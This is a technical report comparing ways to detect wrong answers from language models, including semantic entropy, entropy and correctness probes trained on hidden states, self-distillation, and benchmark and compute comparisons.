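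If the rate of label errors depends on the type of question, the probe can rank questions in the wrong order, and a larger training set only makes it reproduce the mistake more precisely. Suppose a question that asks for a date has a *P* of 0.5, and the labels for date questions are always right. A question that asks for an example of something has a *P* of 0.6, but 35% of the high-entropy questions of this type are labeled "low". The probe then outputs 0.50 for the date question and 0.39 (0.6 × 0.65) for the other, which reverses their order.

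Errors of this kind are likely because small samples miss more meanings when a question has many possible answers, and entailment models are less reliable on particular kinds of answer, such as a year compared with a full date. The BioASQ results suggest that hidden states contain information about question type, so a probe can learn for which questions the labels tend to be too high or too low.

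If the test labels are noisy too, the measured AUROC for recovering entropy will usually be too low, because even a perfect probe's predictions wouldn't match some of the labels. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers avoids this problem because it isn't measured against entropy labels.

Kossen and colleagues always use ten samples per question, so their results don't show how many a probe needs. The same 20,000 samples could label 2,000 questions with ten answers each or 4,000 with five. Five might be better if the errors are mostly random, since the probe would be trained on twice as many questions. But the shortfall would also be larger. In the example, the chance that all the answers agree would rise from 35% to 59%.

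### Better estimates from few samples

One way to correct the shortfall is to estimate how much of the distribution the sample has missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, and their methods use the number of species seen only once. If *f*₁ of the *n* sampled answers have a meaning that appears only once, the estimated coverage of the sample is *C* = 1 − *f*₁/*n*. The Chao–Shen estimator, named after two statisticians, uses this coverage to adjust the entropy:

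$$\hat H = -\sum_k \frac{C p_k \ln(C p_k)}{1-(1-C p_k)^n}$$

The numerator scales down each observed share *p*ₖ to leave room for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that reduced share appears in the sample at least once, so dividing by it gives more weight to meanings the sample could easily have missed. For a split of 7, 2 and 1, the coverage is 0.9 and the estimate rises from 0.80 to 1.00 nats.

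The correction does nothing when all ten answers agree, because no meaning appears only once. In the two-meaning example, the 35% of labels that were wrongly zero stay at zero, while the label for a nine-to-one split rises from the correct 0.33 to 0.53. The average estimate moves from 0.27 to 0.35, closer to the true 0.33, but the typical error grows from 0.22 to 0.26. The correction is more useful when the sampled answers miss many meanings.

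McCabe and colleagues combine this approach with a second estimate of the number of meanings, which uses the entailment model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. They adjust the entropy using the larger of the two numbers. The combined estimator had the lowest error on all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On BioASQ, its mean squared error was between 0.69 and 0.83, less than half that of the uncorrected estimate. It was also better at detecting wrong answers. But it can greatly overestimate the entropy when a very rare meaning appears among the first few samples, as it did for three questions with Gemma 3 12B.

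Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, take a Bayesian approach. They start with a prior belief about how a model's probability is divided among meanings, update it with each sampled answer, and report the average entropy under the updated belief. If there are *K* possible meanings and meaning *j* appears *c*ⱼ times in *N* samples, this average is

$$\mathbb E[H]=\psi(1+K\alpha+N)-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+c_j}{K\alpha+N}\,\psi(\alpha+c_j+1).$$

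Here α sets the strength of the prior and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large inputs. With two possible meanings and α = 1, ten agreeing answers give 0.25 nats instead of zero. In practice *K* is unknown, so the method averages over plausible values, using a separate set of 200 questions to learn how common each value is.

If two models each give ten agreeing answers, counts alone still can't distinguish one that always gives that answer from one that gives it 90% of the time. The full method also uses the probability of each sampled wording. Suppose all ten answers are either "Paris", with probability 0.85, or "It's Paris", with probability 0.05. Their shared meaning then has a probability of at least 0.90, which leaves at most 0.10 for all other meanings. If the two wordings had a total probability of 0.99, at most 0.01 would be left, and the uncertainty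 estimate would be lower. Using these probabilities also lets the method work with a single sample.

Ciosek and colleagues tested the estimator on three models and four datasets. With two samples per question, its mean AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the standard counting estimate. With five samples, the figures were 0.78 and 0.76. The method can also sample adaptively, drawing more answers to a question until the uncertainty about its entropy is low enough. The published paper reports that the method needs 53% as many samples as the counting estimate to match its AUROC, while an earlier version of the paper gives 59%.

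These estimators seem well suited to labelling data for probes. Anyone who can read a model's hidden states can normally read its token probabilities too, so the Bayesian estimate needs no extra access. However, both papers test the estimates directly as uncertainty scores, not as training labels. The Bayesian advantage also shrinks quickly as samples are added, which suggests that the main benefit would be needing fewer samples per label rather than getting much better labels.

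### Learning the whole distribution of answers

Phillips and colleagues' Semantic Self-Distillation, which predicts a whole distribution of meanings, uses neither the entailment labels nor the high-low threshold during its main training. "Distillation" means training a small model, the student, to imitate a teacher that takes more compute to run. Here the teacher is the set of 32 sampled answers to each training question, and the student is the small network that reads the prompt's last hidden state.

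The researchers sampled the answers at temperature 1 and computed an embedding of each. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to compress each embedding to 16 numbers. Similar answers form a cluster in this 16-dimensional space, and different answers usually lie further apart.

The student is a mixture density network, which means that its output describes a probability distribution as a sum of several bell-shaped curves:

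$$q(z\mid h)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(h)\,\mathcal N\!\left(z;\,\mu_k(h),\,\Sigma_k(h)\right)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state and *z* is a point in the embedding space. For each curve, the network outputs a weight π, a centre μ and a set of widths, which determine Σ. Training adjusts the network to make the embeddings of the 32 sampled answers as probable as possible. The students had 1 to 10 curves and roughly 600,000 to 10 million parameters, compared with 3 to 8 billion parameters for the language models.

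The uncertainty score is the order-2 Rényi entropy of this distribution:

$$H_2=-\ln\int q(z\mid h)^2\,dz=-\ln\sum_{i,j}\pi_i\pi_j\,\mathcal N(\mu_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j)$$

The integral is larger when the distribution is more concentrated, so a more spread-out distribution has higher entropy. Two equally wide curves that barely overlap, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, have an entropy 0.20 higher than one curve alone, since −ln(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.20. With equal weights, the difference is 0.69. The researchers chose this entropy because it has an exact formula for a sum of bell-shaped curves, while the more familiar Shannon entropy generally doesn't.

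The method replaces grouping errors with errors in the embeddings. Wider curves also increase the score, so varied wording can look like varied meaning. The method still relies partly on entailment labels, because the researchers chose which layer to read by training ordinary SEPs on every layer.

The student can also score a particular answer by computing how probable its embedding is under the predicted distribution. These scores distinguished a model's answer from an answer to an unrelated question well (AUROC 0.90 to 0.99), but distinguished right answers from wrong ones much less well (0.52 to 0.62). The predicted distribution therefore seems better at identifying the kind of answer that fits a question than at identifying the correct answer.

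### Comparing the student with its teacher

Phillips and colleagues compared the student's entropy with the standard deviation of the 32 embeddings themselves. They used 1,000 test questions each from TriviaQA and MMLU, a set of exam questions that they limited to those a model can answer without seeing the multiple-choice options. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

| Model | TriviaQA, teacher | TriviaQA, student | MMLU, teacher | MMLU, student |
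|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.683 | 0.677 | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.631 | 0.649 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.690 | 0.638 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.666 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.638 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.743 | 0.749 | 0.651 | 0.636 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.699 | 0.711 | 0.623 | 0.620 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.676 | 0.700 | 0.628 | 0.607 |

The student did better for four of the seven models on TriviaQA, but for only one on MMLU. Most of the TriviaQA differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty in each figure (about 0.02), although the gain for Llama 3.2 3B is a clear exception.

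The choice of student also favours the method, because the table uses the network size and number of curves that gave each model the highest AUROC, apparently on the same test questions. Averaged over 16 configurations, the student for Ministral 8B scored 0.721, below its teacher, while the student for Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.712, still above its teacher.

Phillips and colleagues suggest how a student could outperform its teacher. If a model gives the same answer 32 times, the teacher's score is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. The student gives a graded score based on the hidden state, so it can still rank a wrong answer and a right one differently. If 30% of the pairs of wrong and right answers were tied at zero and the student ranked 65% of those pairs correctly, its AUROC would rise by 0.045, because AUROC counts a tie as half correct.

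The paper's other results suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. The teacher's mean AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.699 with embeddings compressed to 16 numbers and 0.757 with 128 numbers. The student's best mean was 0.708, with 16 numbers. Identical answers have identical embeddings at either size, so the more detailed teacher still has those zeros, yet it beats the student by about 0.05. The student therefore has an advantage on TriviaQA only over a teacher that has lost useful detail. The researchers chose 16 because the student learned best at that size, and they expect larger training sets to help it at higher dimensions.

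SEPs also give graded scores to questions with zero entropy, and zeros should be more common in semantic entropy because grouping answers by meaning removes differences in wording. If graded scores on these questions were enough for a probe to beat its teacher, SEPs should often beat semantic entropy. In the same paper, they did so in only 1 of 14 combinations of model and dataset.

Students that imitated the teacher's ranking more closely also tended to detect errors better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across models and network settings. This suggests that most of the useful signal comes from the teacher. Making the students larger barely helped, so their performance is probably limited by the information in the hidden state or the amount of training data. Reading several layers improved results for two of the three models tested but worsened them for Qwen3 4B.

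There is still some reason to think a student could separate right from wrong answers among the zeros. Tan and colleagues found that hidden states can help detect errors a model repeats in every sample, although their classifiers learned from correctness labels. Measuring the student's AUROC only on questions where all 32 answers are identical would test the explanation directly. The teacher's AUROC on these questions would be exactly 0.5, so any consistent improvement would have to come from the student's graded scores.

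## Predicting entropy or predicting correctness, on familiar and unfamiliar data

SEPs are trained to predict how much a model's answers vary, but probes are usually meant to find wrong answers. Correctness probes are trained to do this directly, using answers labeled right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues found that the two kinds of probe detect errors about equally well on familiar data, meaning new questions from the training dataset, but that SEPs do better under distribution shift, when the questions come from a different dataset. Later studies only partly support these findings.

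### What each label records

Labelling an answer as right or wrong requires a reference answer and a way to compare the two. For short answers, Kossen and colleagues measured how many words the model's answer shared with the reference, so "JFK" counts as wrong if the reference is "John F. Kennedy". For sentence-length answers, they asked GPT-4 whether the two answers meant the same thing.

The method used to grade the training answers affects how well a correctness probe performs. Srey and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3 8B on labels from a word-overlap score, an automatic measure of factual agreement, and a language model acting as judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC. All the probes were tested against the same labels. If those labels also came from the judge, which is the paper's default, the comparison favours the probes trained on the judge's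 labels.

Entropy labels need no reference answers, but they measure only how much a model's answers disagree with each other, so a mistake the model keeps repeating gets the label "low". If we ask a model to name any continent and it picks a different one each time, the question gets the label "high" even though every answer is right.

Entropy labels also take more computation to produce. Kossen and colleagues trained both probes on the same number of questions, so the SEPs required about eleven times as many generated answers.

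### Why entropy might transfer better

Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the hidden states should contain information about it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the outside world and on the grader, which can make mistakes. They therefore expect entropy to be easier to predict from hidden states than correctness, as it was in their tests.

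Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) provide some independent support in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question from four Mistral and Llama models, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern. Probes for questions with more than ten different answers reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, while probes for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time reached only 0.59 to 0.67. Widespread disagreement among a model's answers therefore seems much easier to detect from hidden states than a repeated mistake.

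However, a target that is easier to predict isn't necessarily more useful for detecting errors, and it may be easier partly because of shortcuts such as recognising yes-or-no questions.

Kossen and colleagues offer another explanation for the SEPs' better transfer. A correctness probe may learn which topics the model gets wrong in the training dataset, and this pattern may not hold elsewhere. We can see how this would work by splitting the probability of an error into two parts:

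$$P(\text{wrong}\mid h)=P(\text{high}\mid h)\,e_{\text{high}}(h)+\big[1-P(\text{high}\mid h)\big]\,e_{\text{low}}(h)$$

Here *P*(high | *h*) is the probability that a question with a hidden state like *h* has high entropy. The two *e* terms are the model's error rates on high-entropy and low-entropy questions with such a hidden state. An SEP estimates only *P*(high | *h*), while a correctness probe estimates the whole sum.

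Suppose the probability of high entropy is 0.3 for a geography question and 0.5 for a chemistry question. In both subjects, the model gets 80% of high-entropy questions wrong. Many geography questions in the training dataset are about renamed countries, and the model always gives the old name. It therefore gets 50% of low-entropy geography questions wrong, compared with 10% in chemistry. A new dataset has no questions about renamed countries, so the model gets only 10% of its low-entropy geography questions wrong.

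| | Geography | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of high entropy | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Probability of a wrong answer, training dataset | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Probability of a wrong answer, new dataset | 0.31 | 0.45 |

A correctness probe learns to rank geography as riskier, which is correct on the training dataset but not on the new one. An SEP ranks chemistry as riskier on both datasets, which is correct only on the new one. The two probes would rank questions identically if *e*_high and *e*_low were the same for every kind of question and *e*_high were larger than *e*_low.

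The example assumes that the SEP's estimates stay accurate on the new dataset. They may not, because an SEP can also learn shortcuts from its training data.

### Kossen and colleagues' comparison

Kossen and colleagues tested both probes on six combinations of model and answer length. On familiar data, the SEP's average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was between 2.0 points lower and 2.8 points higher than the correctness probe's (a point is 0.01). The SEP scored higher in three of the six comparisons. The results varied so much between datasets that none of the differences is clearly distinguishable from zero.

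On unfamiliar data, the SEP led in all six:

| Model | Answer length | SEP's lead in AUROC points, with standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | Both, tested separately | 7.9 ± 3.0 and 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | One sentence | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

With only four datasets, a lead must be a little over three standard errors to pass the usual 5% significance test. Two of the six leads are smaller than that, but all six are in the same direction, so the overall result is fairly convincing for these models and datasets.

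Kossen and colleagues describe the training procedure inconsistently. In the main text, they train a probe on one dataset and test it on the others, but in the captions of two figures that compare layers, they train on every dataset except the one used for testing. According to the appendix, each probe used for the table was trained on a single dataset, and the score for a test dataset is the average over the probes trained on the other three. The TriviaQA score, for example, averages the results of probes trained on SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open. In the main text, they also describe one of the layer figures as using probes trained on a single dataset, so the captions are probably mistaken.

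A correctness probe that learns which topics are difficult is at a particular disadvantage when it is trained on a single dataset. With several training datasets, a pattern that holds in only one of them would help less in fitting the labels. The table therefore doesn't show how large the SEP's lead would be if both probes were trained on varied data.

The probes also used different layers. Kossen and colleagues chose the best layers for each probe using familiar data, which for Llama 3 70B meant layers 76–80 for the SEP and 31–35 for the correctness probe. Layers that work best on familiar data may not transfer best, so this choice could have affected the SEPs' lead. But it can't explain the whole lead, because SEPs also led across a range of layers when compared layer by layer with correctness probes for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

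For Llama 2 7B, the lead was especially large on BioASQ, which has many low-entropy yes-or-no questions. Guessing should get about half of these right. Llama 2 7B answered only 43% of all BioASQ questions correctly, so it was probably right more often on the yes-or-no questions than on the others. An SEP trained on other data could have gained from this by giving low scores to questions with few possible answers. Repeating the test without the yes-or-no questions would show how much of the lead depends on them.

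Correctness probes did about as well as SEPs on familiar data, which helps separate the two explanations. If correctness were harder to read from hidden states, we might expect these probes to do worse there too. Patterns specific to the training dataset therefore seem the more likely reason for their poor transfer. Word-overlap grading could add to such patterns. For instance, if one dataset has longer reference answers than another, the grader will penalise different wordings in each, and the probe may learn to predict those penalties.

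### Later comparisons

Phillips and colleagues tested both probes in their study of Semantic Self-Distillation, using seven newer models and familiar data. On TriviaQA, the correctness probe had an average AUROC of 0.771 and the SEP 0.759. The gap was larger on MMLU, whose exam questions require more reasoning, with averages of 0.679 and 0.628. Both probes apparently read the layer that the researchers chose for predicting entropy, which would favour the SEP if it favoured either.

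This agrees with the earlier finding that the probes perform similarly on factual questions. It also suggests that correctness is the better target when disagreement is a weaker sign of error, as it was on MMLU.

Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Shed-Hd*, compared the probes on both familiar and unfamiliar data. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model designed to run on devices such as phones, and asked for one-sentence answers. The correctness probe did better in every comparison:

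| Test dataset | Correctness probe, familiar | SEP, familiar | Correctness probe, unfamiliar | SEP, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.677 | 0.605 | 0.542 | 0.519 |
| TriviaQA | 0.703 | 0.645 | 0.655 | 0.622 |
| Jeopardy | 0.698 | 0.656 | 0.646 | 0.586 |

These scores are macro-F1, which evaluates yes-or-no decisions rather than rankings. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the probe flags. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for right answers.

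Macro-F1 puts an SEP at a disadvantage because the SEP's threshold separates high entropy from low entropy, not wrong answers from right ones. Suppose a model gets 67 of 100 questions wrong and an SEP ranks every wrong answer above every right one. If the SEP flags only the top 50, it misses 17 wrong answers and its macro-F1 is 0.82, although its AUROC is 1. The results of Vathul and colleagues are therefore evidence against using an SEP's default threshold to flag errors, but only weak evidence that SEPs rank answers less well.

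When the training data changed, the SEP's score fell less than the correctness probe's on BioASQ and TriviaQA, but more on Jeopardy. This gives limited support to the idea that predicting entropy transfers better than predicting correctness. On BioASQ and TriviaQA, the SEP still scored lower than the correctness probe both before and after the change.

Phillips and colleagues also tested how well their student networks transfer between datasets. Like SEPs, these networks learn from sampled answers instead of correctness labels. They trained students for three models on MMLU and tested them on TriviaQA, then did the reverse. The average AUROC was 0.04 lower on TriviaQA and 0.05 lower on MMLU than for students trained and tested on the same dataset.

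On TriviaQA, this left AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.72. The MMLU students started much closer to the chance level of 0.5, so a similar drop mattered more. Their average fell from 0.64 to 0.59, losing over a third of its margin above chance. The researchers did not run correctness probes in this test, so it shows that dispersion can transfer with modest losses, but not that it transfers better than correctness.

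Some comparisons that appear to include SEPs do not test entropy as a target. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for error detectors, lists an "SEP" that joins the hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of the answer. But this probe is trained to predict whether each answer is correct or a hallucination, so this report counts it as a correctness probe.

### How well correctness probes transfer

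Orgad and colleagues tested correctness probes more broadly, on ten datasets covering factual questions, common-sense reasoning, mathematics and the sentiment of film reviews. They trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Their scoring was generous, because it counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 in case the signal had reversed. Most results were above chance under this scoring, which makes them weaker evidence for a general signal of truthfulness in hidden states than they first seem.

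They then compared the probes with a simpler baseline that needs no training. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting these scores into probabilities. The baseline is the lowest logit among the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. Probes trained on a different dataset rarely beat it.

The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that use similar skills. Probes transferred between TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all depend on recalling facts, and between several common-sense tasks. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

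This is good evidence that correctness probes can fail on a new kind of task, but Orgad and colleagues did not test SEPs, so it does not show that SEPs would do better. Kossen and colleagues' four datasets all consist largely of factual questions, so the SEPs' lead there does not show that they would transfer from trivia to mathematics either.

The blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports more favourable results. It compares a probe's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset with that of a probe trained directly on that dataset. About 36% of the methods reached more than 80% of the directly trained probe's accuracy, and the best reached 92%. But these percentages overstate how well the probes generalise, because random guessing already achieves some accuracy. If the directly trained probe is 90% accurate and half the examples are true, guessing reaches 56% of that probe's accuracy.

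Srey and colleagues tested transfer on newer models, including Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Correctness probes again did clearly worse on unfamiliar datasets, especially when the type of task changed. Probes trained on raw hidden states lost much of the advantage they had on familiar data, while probes trained on some simpler inputs kept more of their performance.

One of these inputs has only three numbers, two that measure how much the hidden states vary across layers and one that gives the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. Three numbers can't carry much information about a question's topic, which may explain why a probe that uses them transfers better. If so, restricting a correctness probe's input might have some of the same benefit as training a probe to predict entropy instead. The best input differed between models, so this isn't a reliable method yet.

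Training on a more varied pool of datasets also seems to make correctness probes more useful on new material, though not dependable. Srey and colleagues pooled about 7,000 graded answers from seven datasets and tested the resulting probes on individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. The best probes were broadly competitive with methods that need no training, including semantic entropy with five samples. But in some subjects the probes were close to chance, and for Gemma and Llama the untrained methods were often as good or better.

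### The limit on what an entropy probe can detect

A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would rank questions exactly as semantic entropy does, so it would have the same AUROC for detecting wrong answers. In the seven-model comparison by Phillips and colleagues, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.804 on TriviaQA and 0.663 on MMLU. The correctness probe's AUROC on MMLU was slightly higher, at 0.679.

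If the probe perfectly predicted only the high or low label, the limit would usually be lower, because all questions with the same label would tie. Suppose 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones come from high-entropy questions. In 56% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer (0.7 × 0.8), the wrong answer has high entropy and the right one has low entropy. In another 38%, both have the same label, and AUROC counts these ties as half. The AUROC for predicting correctness is therefore 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75, even though the probe's AUROC for the label itself is 1.

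An imperfect entropy probe can exceed these limits. It might give a higher score to some low-entropy wrong answers because their hidden states resemble those of high-entropy questions, but training does not reward this. With more, and more accurate, entropy labels, the probe should come closer to semantic entropy, including its failure to detect repeated errors. A correctness probe can keep improving with more correctness labels as long as the hidden states contain further information about errors.

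### Choosing a target

If graded answers from the intended use are available, a correctness probe seems the better default. It avoids the limit set by entropy, and on familiar data it has matched or beaten SEPs in most comparisons. It also may not need many labels, since 256 can be enough. A person could grade that many answers in a little over four hours at a minute each.

An SEP needs no reference answers, so developers can train it on the kinds of question users ask even when nobody can grade the answers. The transfer tests don't measure this advantage. A hospital could sample its model's answers to real clinical questions and train an SEP on them, instead of relying on a correctness probe trained on trivia. The SEP would then be working on familiar data, but it would still miss many errors that the model repeats across samples, which could be a serious problem in medicine.

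The choice is harder when developers have graded answers from one source but expect questions from another. Kossen and colleagues' results favour an SEP if both sources consist of factual questions. However, they tested models from 2023 and 2024 and trained each correctness probe on only one dataset. A correctness probe trained on graded answers from many varied datasets could plausibly do as well or better.

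A small graded sample of the new questions would help to decide. With 100 wrong and 100 right answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03. A sample of that size would give a good indication of a ten-point lead like the one for Mistral 7B, but it is too small to detect a two-point lead.

The better target also depends on the kind of error. Entropy is suitable for arbitrary errors, but correctness labels are better for errors that the model repeats, because they at least mark those answers as wrong. Tan and colleagues' classifiers, which were trained on such labels, detected many of these repeated errors.

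Correctness labels are also better suited to choosing between several answers to the same question, because entropy labels give an SEP no training signal for this task. Orgad and colleagues used a correctness probe to pick one of 30 sampled answers, which improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of TriviaQA questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

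A system could also use both targets, though none of these comparisons tests a probe trained on both. One simple approach would be to train an SEP on a large set of ungraded questions and a correctness probe on a smaller graded set. A further logistic regression could then combine their outputs:

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,s_{\text{SEP}}+c\,s_{\text{corr}})}}$$

Here *s*_SEP is the SEP's output and *s*_corr is the correctness probe's estimate that the answer is wrong. Only *a*, *b* and *c* need fitting, so a small graded sample from the new source could be enough. The fit would give a small weight to the correctness probe if it transferred badly, and a smaller weight to the SEP if the model often repeated its mistakes. The combination would help most when the SEP was trained on many more questions than the correctness probe, since both probes take the same hidden states as input.

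## Accuracy lost and computing saved against sampling

Whichever labels a probe learns from, it is only worth using if it detects errors nearly as well as sampling, or saves enough computation to justify the loss. In their study of Semantic Self-Distillation, Phillips and colleagues compared the methods on seven models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and MMLU. Both probes learned from 4,000 questions in the same dataset and read only the end of the prompt. Semantic entropy used 32 sampled answers per question, about three times the usual number. These are the average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

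| Method | Extra answers per live question | Training labels | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | None | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Correctness probe | 0 | Graded answers | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| SEP | 0 | 32 answers per question, grouped by entailment | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Spread of answer embeddings (the teacher) | 32 | None | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Self-distillation student | 0 | 32 answers per question, as embeddings | 0.708 | 0.623 |

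On TriviaQA, the correctness probe ranks about three fewer pairs in every hundred correctly than semantic entropy does. It keeps 89% of semantic entropy's advantage over the chance level of 0.5, and the SEP keeps 85%. On MMLU, the SEP keeps 79%, while the correctness probe scores slightly higher than sampling.

The differences vary a lot between models. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy beat the correctness probe by 8.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B but trailed it by 2.1 points for Gemma 3 4B. On MMLU, the correctness probe did better for four of the seven models, ranging from 7.4 points ahead (Qwen3 4B) to 4.1 points behind (Llama 3.2 3B). With that much variation, an average lead of 1.6 points is close to a tie.

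Sampling has a larger advantage on TriviaQA when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on the answers with the highest risk scores. Semantic entropy averages 0.73, the correctness probe 0.67 and the SEP 0.65. A random score would get about 0.40, the models' average error rate. The larger gap matters for a system that flags only its riskiest answers.

The comparison may slightly favour the correctness probe because Qwen3 8B graded both the training and test answers. A probe that learned to predict the grader's mistakes would score higher for it. On the other hand, both probes had to score the question before the model answered.

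### Why sampling loses its lead on reasoning questions

Phillips and colleagues chose these datasets because earlier work had found that disagreement is a better sign of error on questions that test knowledge than on questions that require reasoning.

A likely reason is that a reasoning question can lead a model to the same wrong answer repeatedly. If a model hasn't learned where a minor painter was born, nothing in the question favours one wrong town over another, so its answers vary between samples. But if it fails to convert minutes to hours in a physics problem, it will probably produce the same wrong number each time, which gives low entropy.

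Right answers to reasoning questions can also have high entropy. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly seven times out of ten and makes a different mistake each of the other three times. The entropy is 0.94 nats, even if the user sees one of the seven right answers. Semantic entropy would then rank this right answer as riskier than the repeated unit error.

Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers match each other more often, which supports the first part of this explanation. A correctness probe can learn to detect repeated errors, but its AUROC also fell between the two datasets, by 0.09 compared with 0.14 for semantic entropy. A probe may have less to detect at the end of the prompt because the model hasn't yet done the reasoning in which the mistake will occur.

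This comparison covers only two datasets, and MMLU contains both recall and reasoning questions. Reporting results separately for subjects such as history and mathematics would be a better test.

### Sixteen methods on seventeen datasets

*OpenHalDet* covers many more tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. It tests 16 detection methods on 17 datasets with four main models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the benchmark excludes the abstentions. All methods scored the same answers. The sampling methods shared five extra answers per question, drawn at temperature 1, and the trained methods learned from 60% of each dataset.

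The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models. In the first column of results, each dataset has equal weight.

| Method | What it uses | All 17 datasets | Question answering (8) | Mathematics (2) | Code (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Hidden states, trained on graded answers | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| MIND | Hidden states, trained on graded answers | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
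| PRISM | Hidden states after a special prompt, trained on graded answers | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's judgement of its own answer | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Probabilities of five sampled answers | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | Contradictions between the answer and five samples | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
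| Lexical similarity | Shared wording among samples | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | Five samples grouped by meaning | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The best of the trained probes ranked first, followed by scores from a single answer, then sampling. SAPLMA and MIND, small neural networks that read hidden states from the last layer, had their largest lead on tool use, where both averaged 0.89 and the best sampling method averaged 0.72. On code, self-evaluation did slightly better than any probe.

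The developers also tested Llama 3.3 70B on seven of the datasets. SAPLMA averaged 0.76 and MIND 0.80, while no sampling method averaged more than 0.67. The probes' advantage therefore isn't limited to small models, at least on familiar data.

All the trained probes were fitted to graded answers from the same dataset they were tested on, while the sampling methods used none. Correctness probes can lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar data, so these results give little evidence of how the methods would compare on new kinds of question.

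Reading hidden states also isn't enough by itself for an accurate estimate. CCS, which reads them, averaged 0.59. It looks for a direction in hidden states that separates true statements from false ones, and uses correctness labels only to decide which end means "false".

Semantic entropy scores surprisingly low here. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC is 0.71, compared with 0.85 in the comparison by Phillips and colleagues. For Qwen3 8B, the figures are 0.72 and 0.82. Using five samples instead of 32 should reduce accuracy somewhat, but it probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because the two papers' results for Llama 3.2 3B were almost the same (0.79 and 0.81).

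A more likely cause is how the benchmark weights the sampled answers. It converts the log-probability of each whole answer into a weight, apparently without correcting for length. If two answers disagree and have log-probabilities of −5 and −10, the first gets 99.3% of the weight, and the entropy is 0.04 nats, compared with 0.69 if the answers counted equally. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against semantic entropy as Farquhar and colleagues designed it.

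Length-normalised entropy has a similar problem for Qwen3 8B. Its scores match perplexity's exactly on 13 of the 17 datasets. When the software can't find the samples' token probabilities, it uses those of the original answer. It seems to have done so on these datasets, scoring a single answer instead of several samples.

The benchmark also uses the test labels to set whether a method's high scores mean "wrong" or "right", so no method's result can fall below 0.5. This inflates the results of weak methods, especially on small datasets. HumanEval has only 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B, and random scores would average about 0.58 on it. The results for SAPLMA and MIND on large datasets are more trustworthy. On TriviaQA, SAPLMA averaged 0.87 and MIND 0.88, while perplexity averaged 0.82.

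### How much computation each method needs

The computation for one query depends mainly on how many tokens the model processes. Let *T*ₚ be the number of tokens in the prompt, *T*ₐ the number in a typical answer and *c* the computation per token. A plain answer costs about (*T*ₚ + *T*ₐ)*c*. Phillips and colleagues estimate the cost of semantic entropy with *S* samples as

$$C_{\text{sampling}}\approx S\,(T_p+T_a)\,c+C_{\text{entail}}(S^2).$$

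The second term is the computation needed to compare the answers. If all *S* answers have different meanings, the algorithm compares every pair in both directions, which takes *S*(*S* − 1) entailment checks. If they all have the same meaning, it takes only 2(*S* − 1). Ten samples need between 18 and 90 checks, and 32 samples between 62 and 992.

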